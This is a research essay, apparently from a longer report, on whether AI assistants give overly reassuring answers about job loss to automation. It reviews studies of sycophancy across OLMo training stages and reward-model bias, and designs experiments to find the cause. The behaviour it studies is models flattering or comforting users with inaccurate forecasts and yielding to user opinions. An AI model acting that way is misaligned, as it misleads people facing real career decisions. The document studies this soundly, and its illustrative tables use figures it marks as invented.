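Claude rated accountants as highly exposed to AI, while Gemini rated them as much less exposed. According to Mint's *Researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude which jobs are most exposed*, the models disagreed most about supervisory jobs and jobs that mix mental and physical work, and agreed more about physical jobs. An accountant who asked two assistants how exposed the profession was could therefore get quite different answers, even if both had read the same task descriptions.

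A British study found a similar spread but more agreement between the models. In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025) had nine models estimate whether AI could cut the time for various tasks by at least a quarter, then weighted the tasks by how important workers said they were. The share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending on the model. But the models ranked jobs in much the same order, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.92.

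Part of that wide range probably comes from the cutoff. If many jobs score around 0.45, a model that rates every job 0.1 higher will put them all above the cutoff, so a small difference in ratings can greatly change the headline figure.

Yin told Northwestern that her models' rankings barely correlated, which seems hard to reconcile with the British result. Differences in method may explain some of the disagreement. Henseke and colleagues had the models rate 44 general activities, such as problem analysis, within 25 broad groups of occupations, and applied the same workers' weights to every model's ratings. Shared weights would tend to make the final rankings look alike.

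#### A bias that every model shares

Disagreement between models shows that at least some of them are wrong. It doesn't show which, or whether the whole group leans one way. Henseke and colleagues make this explicit by splitting each rating into four parts:

$$\text{rating} = \text{true exposure} + \text{shared bias} + \text{the model's own bias} + \text{noise}$$

Averaging over many models shrinks the last two parts but not the shared bias. Henseke and colleagues found that averaging nine models instead of using one raised the reliability of the ratings from 0.75 to 0.96, but reliability here means that another similar panel would give much the same ranking, not that the ranking is accurate. If preference-based fine-tuning had made every assistant too reassuring, the assistants would agree with one another, and a study that treated their consensus as the truth would find no bias.

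Henseke and colleagues checked their index against workers' reports of using AI and found it had some predictive value. This supports the index's ranking of jobs more than its overall level, which is where a general lean towards reassurance would show up.

They also found that switching between versions of one company's model changed the ratings as much as switching between companies. A finding that one model underrates accountants' exposure might therefore not hold for the version released a few months later.

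Mouchel (2026) argues in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* that researchers should base these ratings on evidence about what AI systems can do, because a model's unaided judgment is a poor guide to it. Yin and colleagues add that the method is circular, since it uses the technology under study to do the measuring. These are serious objections for labor economics, but unaided ratings are more useful for detecting bias in the models, because a model's bias has less influence on its ratings when it has good evidence.

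The circularity also affects the evidence used to judge models' answers. Henseke and colleagues list earlier work by Brynjolfsson and colleagues among the studies that used model-generated ratings of exposure. The finding that young workers have lost ground in exposed occupations depends on which occupations count as exposed, so if a model helped decide that, the finding isn't fully independent of the models it would be used to judge. Yin and colleagues found that the choice of model could turn a significant negative link between exposure and county employment into a positive but statistically insignificant one.

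A high exposure rating also doesn't necessarily lead to an alarming answer, because the effect on jobs depends on demand too. Two models could give accountancy the same rating, but one could reassure an accountant because it predicts that lower prices will bring in enough new work to keep accountants employed, while the other predicts they won't.

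## Experiments that could separate the explanations

If only one of the five explanations were true, six experiments would probably turn out as follows.

| Experiment | Raters prefer reassurance | Models comfort anxious users | Rules discourage bad news | Pretraining text was optimistic | Reassurance is accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same questions at every training stage | Reassurance rises at the preference stage | It rises in answers to distressed users | It rises at the stage that uses the rule | The base model is already reassuring | Answers match the evidence for each occupation |
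| Reward models score edited answers | Hopeful forecasts score higher | They score higher when the user is distressed | Bleak forecasts lose points, however kind the wording | Scores depend on the reward model's base | The accurate forecast scores higher |
| Audit of preference data | Reassuring answers win, other things being equal | They win mainly when the user is distressed | They win mainly where raters followed the rule | No clear winner | They win only when they are accurate |
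| Belief and distress varied separately | Little difference between users | Distress brings more reassurance | Little difference | Little difference | Only relevant facts change the answer |
| Retraining with new raters or rules | New raters change the answers | New raters change answers to distressed users | Removing the rule changes the answers | Little change | Little change, if the raters are well informed |
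| Pretraining text crossed with preference data | Preferences matter | Preferences matter, mainly for distressed users | Preferences matter if the pairs follow the rule | Text matters | Neither matters much |

Real results would be less clear-cut, since several explanations may be partly true and some predict the same result. For example, a rise in reassuring answers at the preference stage could come from raters' tastes, a habit of comforting people or a written rule. Telling these apart would take at least one more experiment.

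All six experiments can use the same set of questions, which should cover occupations with good and bad prospects, experienced workers and new graduates, and near and distant dates. Some should be about the chance of keeping a job and others about the chance of losing it, so that researchers can average the two implied forecasts and avoid the flaw in the *OptimismBench* score. The rest should be open-ended, like the accountant's original question, because few people ask a chatbot for a percentage.

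### The same questions at every training stage

Some developers release a copy of their model, called a checkpoint, from the end of each training stage. The OLMo family, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is especially useful because its training data are also public. Ai2's announcements from between August and November 2026 include no general-purpose OLMo newer than versions 3 and 3.1. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists the checkpoint names.

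| Model | Base | After example answers | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | Olmo-3-1025-7B | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct-DPO | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Olmo-3-1125-32B | Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct-SFT | Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct-DPO | Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct |
| Tülu 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B, from Meta | Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT | Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B |

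The researchers would ask every checkpoint the same questions and compare the share of reassuring answers from one stage to the next. Comparing only the base and final models wouldn't show which stage caused a change. Suppose the share was 50% in the base model, 70% after training on example answers, 72% after DPO and 71% at the end. Someone who saw only the first and last figures might attribute the 21-point rise to the preference data, which had contributed 2 points.

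Yang, Zehr and colleagues ran this kind of test for sycophancy in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), using three open models and three benchmarks. The preference stage raised the sycophancy score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. One benchmark measures how far a model protects the user's self-image, mostly when giving personal advice. On that benchmark, OLMo 3 7B scored 52.9% as a base model, 83.9% after training on example answers and 87.9% after the preference stage (DPO).

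*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result for the same model. The rate at which the model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected rose from 12% after training on example answers to 32% after DPO. On the most similar benchmark that Yang and colleagues used, it rose only from 60.5% to 63.8%. The two tests used different questions and objections. Researchers studying job loss should therefore choose their questions before they see any results, and try several wordings of each.

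Base models need extra help because they don't reliably answer questions. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) gave them three example exchanges first, in one version with formatting such as lists and in another without it. Here the examples should be about an unrelated topic such as cooking, since a single upbeat answer about careers could make the model's own answers more upbeat. It would also help to compare the probabilities each checkpoint assigns to two prewritten answers, one reassuring and one alarming. This comparison works even if a base model writes poor answers.

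The base model may already have learned some of an assistant's habits. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied 741 checkpoints of 30 models. In OLMo 3 7B, the tendency to give way to a user's opinion jumped during mid-training, a late part of pretraining whose data include instructions. An opposing opinion had made the model 24 percentage points more likely to change its verdict, and within 2,000 training steps this effect grew to 59 points. The test should therefore include a checkpoint from before mid-training.

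Huang and Cai also found that models with similar average scores often gave way on different questions. Likewise, a model's answers could be equally reassuring on average before and after DPO, but become more optimistic about clerks and less optimistic about accountants. Researchers should report the results for each question as well as the overall share.

#### Who chose the preferred answers

The main confound is that the preferences in OLMo 3 don't come from human raters. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the roughly 260,000 preference pairs built for the chat models. In about half, the preferred answer came from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion. GPT-4.1 judged most of the others. A rise in reassurance at this stage would show that the pairs mattered, but it would be weak evidence of what people like.

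Preference pairs don't have to include examples of a behavior to affect it. Blank and colleagues found no clear examples in the OLMo data of a model giving in to a mistaken user. But the large Qwen model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one, and training a model to prefer the large one's answers seems to have made it more sycophantic too. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers were preferred, the trained model's sycophancy rate fell to 0.6%.

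The same could happen with reassurance. Asking both Qwen models the job questions before testing OLMo would help check this. If the large one is much more reassuring, a rise in OLMo's reassurance at the DPO stage may reflect that difference. Tülu 3 would be a useful comparison because its preference pairs came from a more varied group of models, with GPT as the judge, and Blank and colleagues found that its sycophancy fell slightly at the DPO stage.

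OLMo also allows a comparison between two post-training routes from the same base model. The Instruct models learn from pairs of chat answers, while the Think models learn from pairs that differ in the quality of their reasoning. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) found that a bias towards harmless options appeared at DPO in the 32B Instruct model, but not at any stage in the Think model. If reassurance followed the same pattern, the chat pairs would be a more likely cause than DPO itself.

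The Instruct models begin their example-answer stage from a Think checkpoint, not from the base model, so any change between the base and Instruct-SFT checkpoints includes the effects of two rounds of training on example answers.

Testing other model families would help show whether a result was peculiar to OLMo. *Coopshift* (2026) lists base, example-answer and preference-trained checkpoints for seven models, and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* describes a larger model, with 16 billion parameters. Apertus 1.5 8B, one of the models in *Represented but misread* (2026), would be especially useful because its reinforcement learning comes before DPO instead of after it. A jump at DPO in both Apertus and OLMo would be harder to explain as a general effect of late training.

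### Reward models and edited answers

The stage test shows when answers change, but a reward model's scores could show which part of an answer the training favors. The model would score sets of answers that vary the forecast and the tone separately. The scores here are invented.

| | Warm | Neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Hopeful | "I know this is a worrying time. You'll probably keep your job." (2.0) | "This is a common question at present. You'll probably keep your job." (1.2) |
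| Bleak | "I know this is a worrying time. You'll probably lose your job." (1.7) | "This is a common question at present. You'll probably lose your job." (0.9) |

The hopeful forecast adds 0.3 to the score and the warm tone adds 0.8. A researcher who compared only the warm, hopeful answer with the neutral, bleak one would find a gap of 1.1, which implies that raters would choose the warm, hopeful answer 75% of the time. If both answers had the same tone, the gap would be 0.3, which implies that raters would choose the hopeful one only 57% of the time.

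The question can also supply the facts. In one version, the accountant's employer has announced that it will keep all ten of its accountants. In the other, it will keep only two, chosen by lottery. The hopeful answer is right in the first version and wrong in the second, so a reward model that scores answers for accuracy should reverse its ranking. If it still ranked the hopeful answer higher in the second version, that would be good evidence of a bias towards reassurance, and judging accuracy wouldn't require a ten-year forecast.

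For longer, more natural answers, researchers would probably have a language model do the editing. But a model told to make an answer gloomier may also fix its typos or tidy its formatting, and those changes affect the score. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem by rewriting each answer twice. The model turns a hopeful answer into a bleak one, then makes the bleak one hopeful again. The researchers compare the two rewrites and ignore the original, so typo fixes that appear in both cancel out.

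This works only if the accidental changes are the same in both directions, and for job loss they could easily differ. An assistant asked to write bad news might add a consoling plan that it wouldn't add to good news. People would need to check a sample of the rewrites for this.

The wording of the question also matters. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) found that reward models were more sensitive to positive words when the prompt asked about the best thing ever, and to negative words when it asked about the worst. "Will I lose my job?" may therefore raise the scores of bleak answers because they match the question. To control for this, half the questions should ask about keeping the job instead.

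*DynaCF* (2026) suggests a further check: hold one of the two competing answers fixed, change only surface features such as tone or length in the other, and record whether the winner changes. If removing "I know this is a worrying time" made a hopeful answer lose, the reward model would probably be responding to kindness more than to the forecast.

The main confound is the language model that a reward model starts from, because Christian and colleagues found that reward models keep some of the values of their base models. Their released reward models would suit this test well, since they include versions built on Llama and Gemma and trained on the same preference comparisons. If only the Llama version preferred hopeful forecasts about employment, its base model would be the likely cause. If both versions did, the comparisons would be a plausible cause, although the two base models could also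 have learned the same optimism from similar text.

A gap in the scores wouldn't prove that training changes the answers. Researchers could generate many answers to each question, use the reward model to pick the highest-scoring one, and see whether the chosen answers become more reassuring as the number of candidates grows. Shapira and colleagues used this method for false beliefs.

### An audit of public preference data

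Public datasets of answer comparisons could show more directly whether people choose reassuring answers. The best are those where people made the choices, including HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. OLMo's pairs are much less suitable because when an answer is preferred for coming from a larger model, its win rate reflects the difference between the two models.

Researchers would first have to find the questions about losing work in each dataset. Bhatia and colleagues did this for other topics by turning their test questions and each dataset's entries into numerical representations of meaning, then keeping the entries similar enough to the test questions. A person could check the results and remove questions that only mention a job in passing. Graders would then judge how reassuring each answer was without knowing which one had been preferred.

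The analysis should compare answers that differ in reassurance but are otherwise alike. A simple model for the probability $P$ that the first of two answers wins is

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = b_1R + b_2L + b_3C + b_4V$$

where $R$, $L$, $C$ and $V$ are the differences between the two answers in reassurance, length, accuracy and practical advice. Suppose $b_1$ is 0.4 when the model includes only reassurance, and 0.1 with the other three included. The first figure means that a reassuring answer wins about 60% of the time, and the second means that it wins only 52.5% of the time against an otherwise similar answer. Most of the apparent taste for reassurance would then be a taste for something else.

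*Dataset Featurization* (2025) fitted a model with 50 features to HH-RLHF, and two of the strongest positive features were educational content and clearly separated sections. An answer that tells an accountant to take a course and lists three ways to start has both. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) instead uses a language model to infer, from features such as an answer's tone or how informative it is, why raters chose it. But those reasons are guesses, and raters could have given a better account if they had been asked at the time.

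If people like reassuring answers because those answers usually come with a plan, controlling for advice removes part of the effect researchers want to measure. They should report the results with and without that control.

The audit may find too few relevant comparisons. Distinguishing a 60% preference for reassuring answers from no preference takes about 194 pairs that contain one reassuring and one alarming answer. According to Ettinger and colleagues, the OLMo preference data include 30,248 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. If one in 1,000 were about losing work, that would provide about 30 pairs, and in many of them both answers would probably be similarly reassuring or alarming. Researchers could add questions about other worrying prospects, such as illness or debt, but the audit would then provide less evidence about how job loss is treated.

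I worry most that an audit of the training data might miss the cause. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 of the examples most associated with sycophancy, and this had little effect on the trained model. The signal seemed to be spread thinly over the whole dataset. If the signal for reassurance is spread the same way, an audit could find no preference for reassurance in questions about jobs, and a model trained on the data could still become more reassuring.

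### A user's belief and a user's distress

When the user is a pessimist, a model's tendencies to agree with and comfort the user can cancel out, so the messages should vary the user's belief and distress separately. The shares of reassuring answers in this table are invented.

| | Expects to lose the job | Gives no forecast | Expects to keep the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 45% | 60% | 70% |
| Distressed | 60% | 75% | 80% |

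Pessimism lowers the share by 15 points and distress raises it by 15, so the two effects cancel out. A researcher who compared only the distressed pessimist with the calm user who gave no forecast would see 60% for both, and might conclude that the model ignored the user's state of mind.

Distress about a job is hard to separate from evidence about it. Someone who can't sleep may have heard about layoffs, and a sensible adviser would take that into account. The experiment therefore needs some messages in which the distress has another cause, such as "My father is in hospital and I'm barely sleeping. Will AI take my job as an accountant?" A father's illness has no bearing on demand for accountants, so a more optimistic forecast than the model gives to the question alone would be fairly clear evidence that it is comforting the user.

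The calm messages should contain a neutral sentence of about the same length, because any extra sentence can change an answer. Huang and Cai found that, at one point during pretraining, OLMo 3 7B changed its verdict 46% of the time after a line that put no pressure on it. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) found that the effect of adding "right?" to a question in four open models ranged from −3 to +16 across training stages. If the pessimist's message is "AI will take my job, won't it?", the optimist's should therefore have a similar ending.

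Researchers could run this experiment on every checkpoint with little extra work. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* found that agreement with a user's stated opinion rose most sharply during DPO in OLMo 3.1 32B, from +19 to +42. If the effect of distress also rose during DPO, reassurance and agreement might have a common cause. If the effect was already present after training on example answers, preference-based fine-tuning would be a less likely cause.

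### Retraining with different raters or rules

Researchers could test human preferences directly by changing only the raters. They would start from the OLMo 3 7B checkpoint trained on example answers but not on preference data. They would collect a few thousand questions with two answers each and have two groups of people judge the same pairs. They would then train one copy of the model on each group's choices, with identical settings, and compare the copies' answers about jobs.

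The obvious groups to compare are people with secure jobs and people who recently lost their jobs. However, these groups also differ in age, education and knowledge of the labor market, so a difference between the two models trained on each group's preferences wouldn't show that job security caused it.

An experiment could randomly assign half the raters to read a one-page summary of the labor evidence before they start, and the other half to read a page on an unrelated subject. If the informed raters chose the reassuring answer as often as the others, ignorance of the evidence would be a poor explanation for their preference. Another experiment could randomly assign people to judge answers to their own question or to a stranger's.

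Existing datasets can't replace this experiment. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that public data usually contain the question, the answers and the choice, and sometimes a timestamp or rater ID, but almost never the rater's workload, breaks or previous tasks. A new study could record all of these. It would also need many raters, because even 10,000 judgments from 20 people are mostly evidence about those 20 people.

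To test the effect of written rules, researchers can replace the raters with an AI judge. It would judge every pair of answers twice, once with the full set of principles and once with a single sentence replaced by a neutral one of similar length. The replaced sentence could be OpenAI's sentence about progress creating opportunities, or any instruction not to distress the user. Before training a model, the researchers should count how many of the judge's choices changed. If almost none did, the rule is very unlikely to be an important cause of reassurance in a model trained on that judge's choices.

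If deleting the sentence had no effect on the judge's choices, the rule could still be influencing them, because the judge might have learned it during its own training. It would help to repeat the experiment with a judge from another company, or to replace the sentence with its opposite.

Blank and colleagues showed that this kind of retraining is practical by training 15 versions of OLMo 3 7B from one checkpoint, changing only which models supplied the preferred and rejected answers. Their results also suggest that if a more reassuring model writes most of the preferred answers, the trained model could pick up its tendencies even from answers about cooking or code. Both answers in each pair should therefore come from the same model.

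### Crossing pretraining text with preference data

The strongest design changes the pretraining text and the preferences independently. Researchers would start from an OLMo checkpoint taken before mid-training and make two versions of the mid-training data. One would add optimistic articles about automation, and the other would add pessimistic articles on the same subjects, matched for length and source type. They would then fine-tune both models on the same example answers, with anything about job loss removed.

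Each model would next get one of two sets of preference data, making four models in total. Reassuring and alarming answers each win half the time in the neutral set, while the reassuring answer wins more often in the reassuring set. Bhatia and colleagues' synthetic pairs shifted a model's stances, so the preference half of the design should be feasible.

The cost looks manageable for a university group with some funding. Ettinger and colleagues report mid-training the 32B model in two runs, each taking about a day and a half on 512 processors. At the price they use, $2 per processor-hour, each run costs roughly $37,000. A 7B model should be considerably cheaper.

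Suppose the four models gave these shares of reassuring answers. All the figures are invented.

| | Neutral preferences | Reassuring preferences | Effect of preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic text | 40% | 55% | 15 points |
| Optimistic text | 60% | 85% | 25 points |
| Effect of text | 20 points | 30 points | |

On average, the text has an effect of 25 points and the preferences have an effect of 20. The effect of the text is 10 points larger under reassuring preferences than under neutral ones, so adding the two averages doesn't fully describe the results. Someone who ran only the neutral half of the experiment would underestimate the effect of the text, and someone who used only pessimistic text would underestimate the effect of the preferences.

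These numbers would be evidence that rater preferences and pretraining text can each produce reassuring answers. They wouldn't measure how much each contributes to ChatGPT's or Claude's answers, because the size of each effect depends on how much text the researchers add and how lopsided they make the preferences. For example, doubling the number of optimistic articles might make pretraining text look far more important.

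Under the standard theory of RLHF, the models' different starting points would not explain the extra 10 points. In that theory, a given reward gap multiplies the odds of a reassuring answer by a fixed factor, if all answers of the same kind get the same score. With pessimistic text, reassuring preferences raise the odds from 40:60 to 55:45, a factor of about 1.83. The same factor would take the optimistic model from 60% to 73%, but the table shows 85%, so something else would have to explain the other 12 points.

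#### Why the reward model needs a fixed base

One possible reason is that the reward models differ. A developer might build each reward model from the same model it will help train. The optimistic assistant's reward model would then also have been trained on the optimistic articles, and might score reassuring answers higher regardless of which answers the raters preferred.

The researchers should therefore train one reward model for each set of preferences, build both from the same separate base model, and use each with both assistants. The reward model trained on reassuring preferences would then give the same answer the same score whichever assistant wrote it. If the optimistic assistant still reached 85%, an inherited bias in its reward model couldn't be the reason. Its hopeful answers might instead earn higher scores because they were better written than the pessimistic assistant's.

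DPO would avoid the problem because it has no separate reward model. Researchers who care mainly about RLHF could instead add a second version of the experiment in which each reward model does share the assistant's base. The difference between the two versions' results would estimate how much optimism enters through the reward model.

A model given neutral text and one given no preference training would also be sensible additions. Without them, a 20-point gap between the models given optimistic and pessimistic text could mean that the optimistic articles raised the share, the pessimistic ones lowered it, or both.

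### How many answers and how many models

Suppose researchers want to detect a 10-point difference between two groups of answers, with shares near 50%. The usual formula for the number of answers per group is

$$n = \frac{2p(1-p)(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2} = \frac{2 \times 0.25 \times 7.84}{0.01} = 392$$

Here $p$ is the typical share and $d$ is the difference. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding a difference when none exists, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding one that exists. Detecting a 5-point difference would take four times as many answers, or 1,568 per group.

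The formula assumes that the answers are independent, but a model's answers to the same question, such as the accountant's, tend to resemble one another. If $m$ is the number of answers per question and $\rho$ is the correlation between answers to the same question, the required number of answers grows by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$. With ten answers per question and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so each group needs about 1,450 answers to 145 questions. Writing more questions is usually better than collecting more answers to each. Asking both models the same questions also helps, because a question that always gets a hopeful answer then affects both groups equally.

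Detecting the extra 10 points in the crossed design is harder because that figure is a difference between two differences. It requires about 784 independent answers from each of the four models.

The number of models may matter more than the number of answers, because two training runs with identical data can differ by chance. If the share of reassuring answers typically varied by 5 percentage points from run to run, the difference between two single models would vary by about 7 points, however many questions they answered. Training four copies of each model would cut that to about 3.5 points. With only one model of each kind, researchers could collect 10,000 answers, get a result that looks very precise, and still mistake a chance difference between training runs for an effect of the text.

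### Grading without knowing the source

Graders should see each question and answer, but not the model's name, its training stage or the purpose of the experiment. Removing the formatting would also help, since lists and bold headings could reveal that an answer came from a later stage. Graders should score the stated probability, the choice of facts, the tone and the advice separately.

Before anyone reads an answer, a small panel of economists and forecasters should write down a reasonable range for each question. If the range for the chance of an experienced accountant losing their job by 2030 were 5% to 25%, an answer of 2% would be slightly too reassuring, 10% would be fine and 40% would be too alarming. For a recent graduate, the panel would need a separate question about the chance of finding a first job.

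This step could change how the results of the crossed experiment are interpreted. Suppose the evidence supported a reassuring answer to 70% of the questions. The model at 85% would be too reassuring overall, but the model at 40% would be not reassuring enough, and twice as far from the right share. Even a model at exactly 70% could be wrong about every occupation that mattered, so graders would need to compare each answer with the range for that question.

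A language model could do most of the grading, with people checking a sample. Two of the researchers in Bhatia and colleagues' study checked 100 of GPT-4o's judgments about stances and agreed with 92% of them. Forecasts may be harder to grade because many are vague, and a grading model that is itself biased towards reassurance might fail to flag answers that are too hopeful. Graders should be able to mark vague answers as unclear, and researchers should report how often they do.

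Some forecasts may be too hopeful only because the model's training data are old. To check, researchers could ask every question twice, once alone and once with a short summary of current evidence. If the summary brought the answers into the panel's range, the model's knowledge was probably out of date. If the answers stayed too hopeful, outdated knowledge would be a much weaker explanation.

### The limits of small models

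Most of these experiments would use models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, far smaller and weaker than the leading assistants. A small model might be unable to weigh a labor projection properly, and so ignore evidence in the summary that a stronger model could use. Size may also change the biases. Blank and colleagues found that larger models were often more sycophantic, and Christian and colleagues found that the difference in values between Llama and Gemma generally grew with model size.

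Training methods differ too. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* found that recent frontier models resisted the pressure to agree when a user added "right?", but the open models it tested did not at any stage of training. It suggests that the leading developers may use a training step missing from the open recipes. Such a step could also affect how their assistants talk about jobs.

One model's behavior can be a poor predictor of another's, even when they share a base model. For Tülu 3 8B, Huang and Cai tried to predict the questions on which the finished model would give in to pressure. Using its own DPO checkpoint removed 85% of the prediction error that remained after accounting for its answers without pressure. Using a different assistant built on the same base removed only 19%. An experiment on OLMo could therefore show that preference data can make a model's answers about work too hopeful,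 but OpenAI or Anthropic would have to test their own checkpoints to find out whether that had happened to ChatGPT or Claude.
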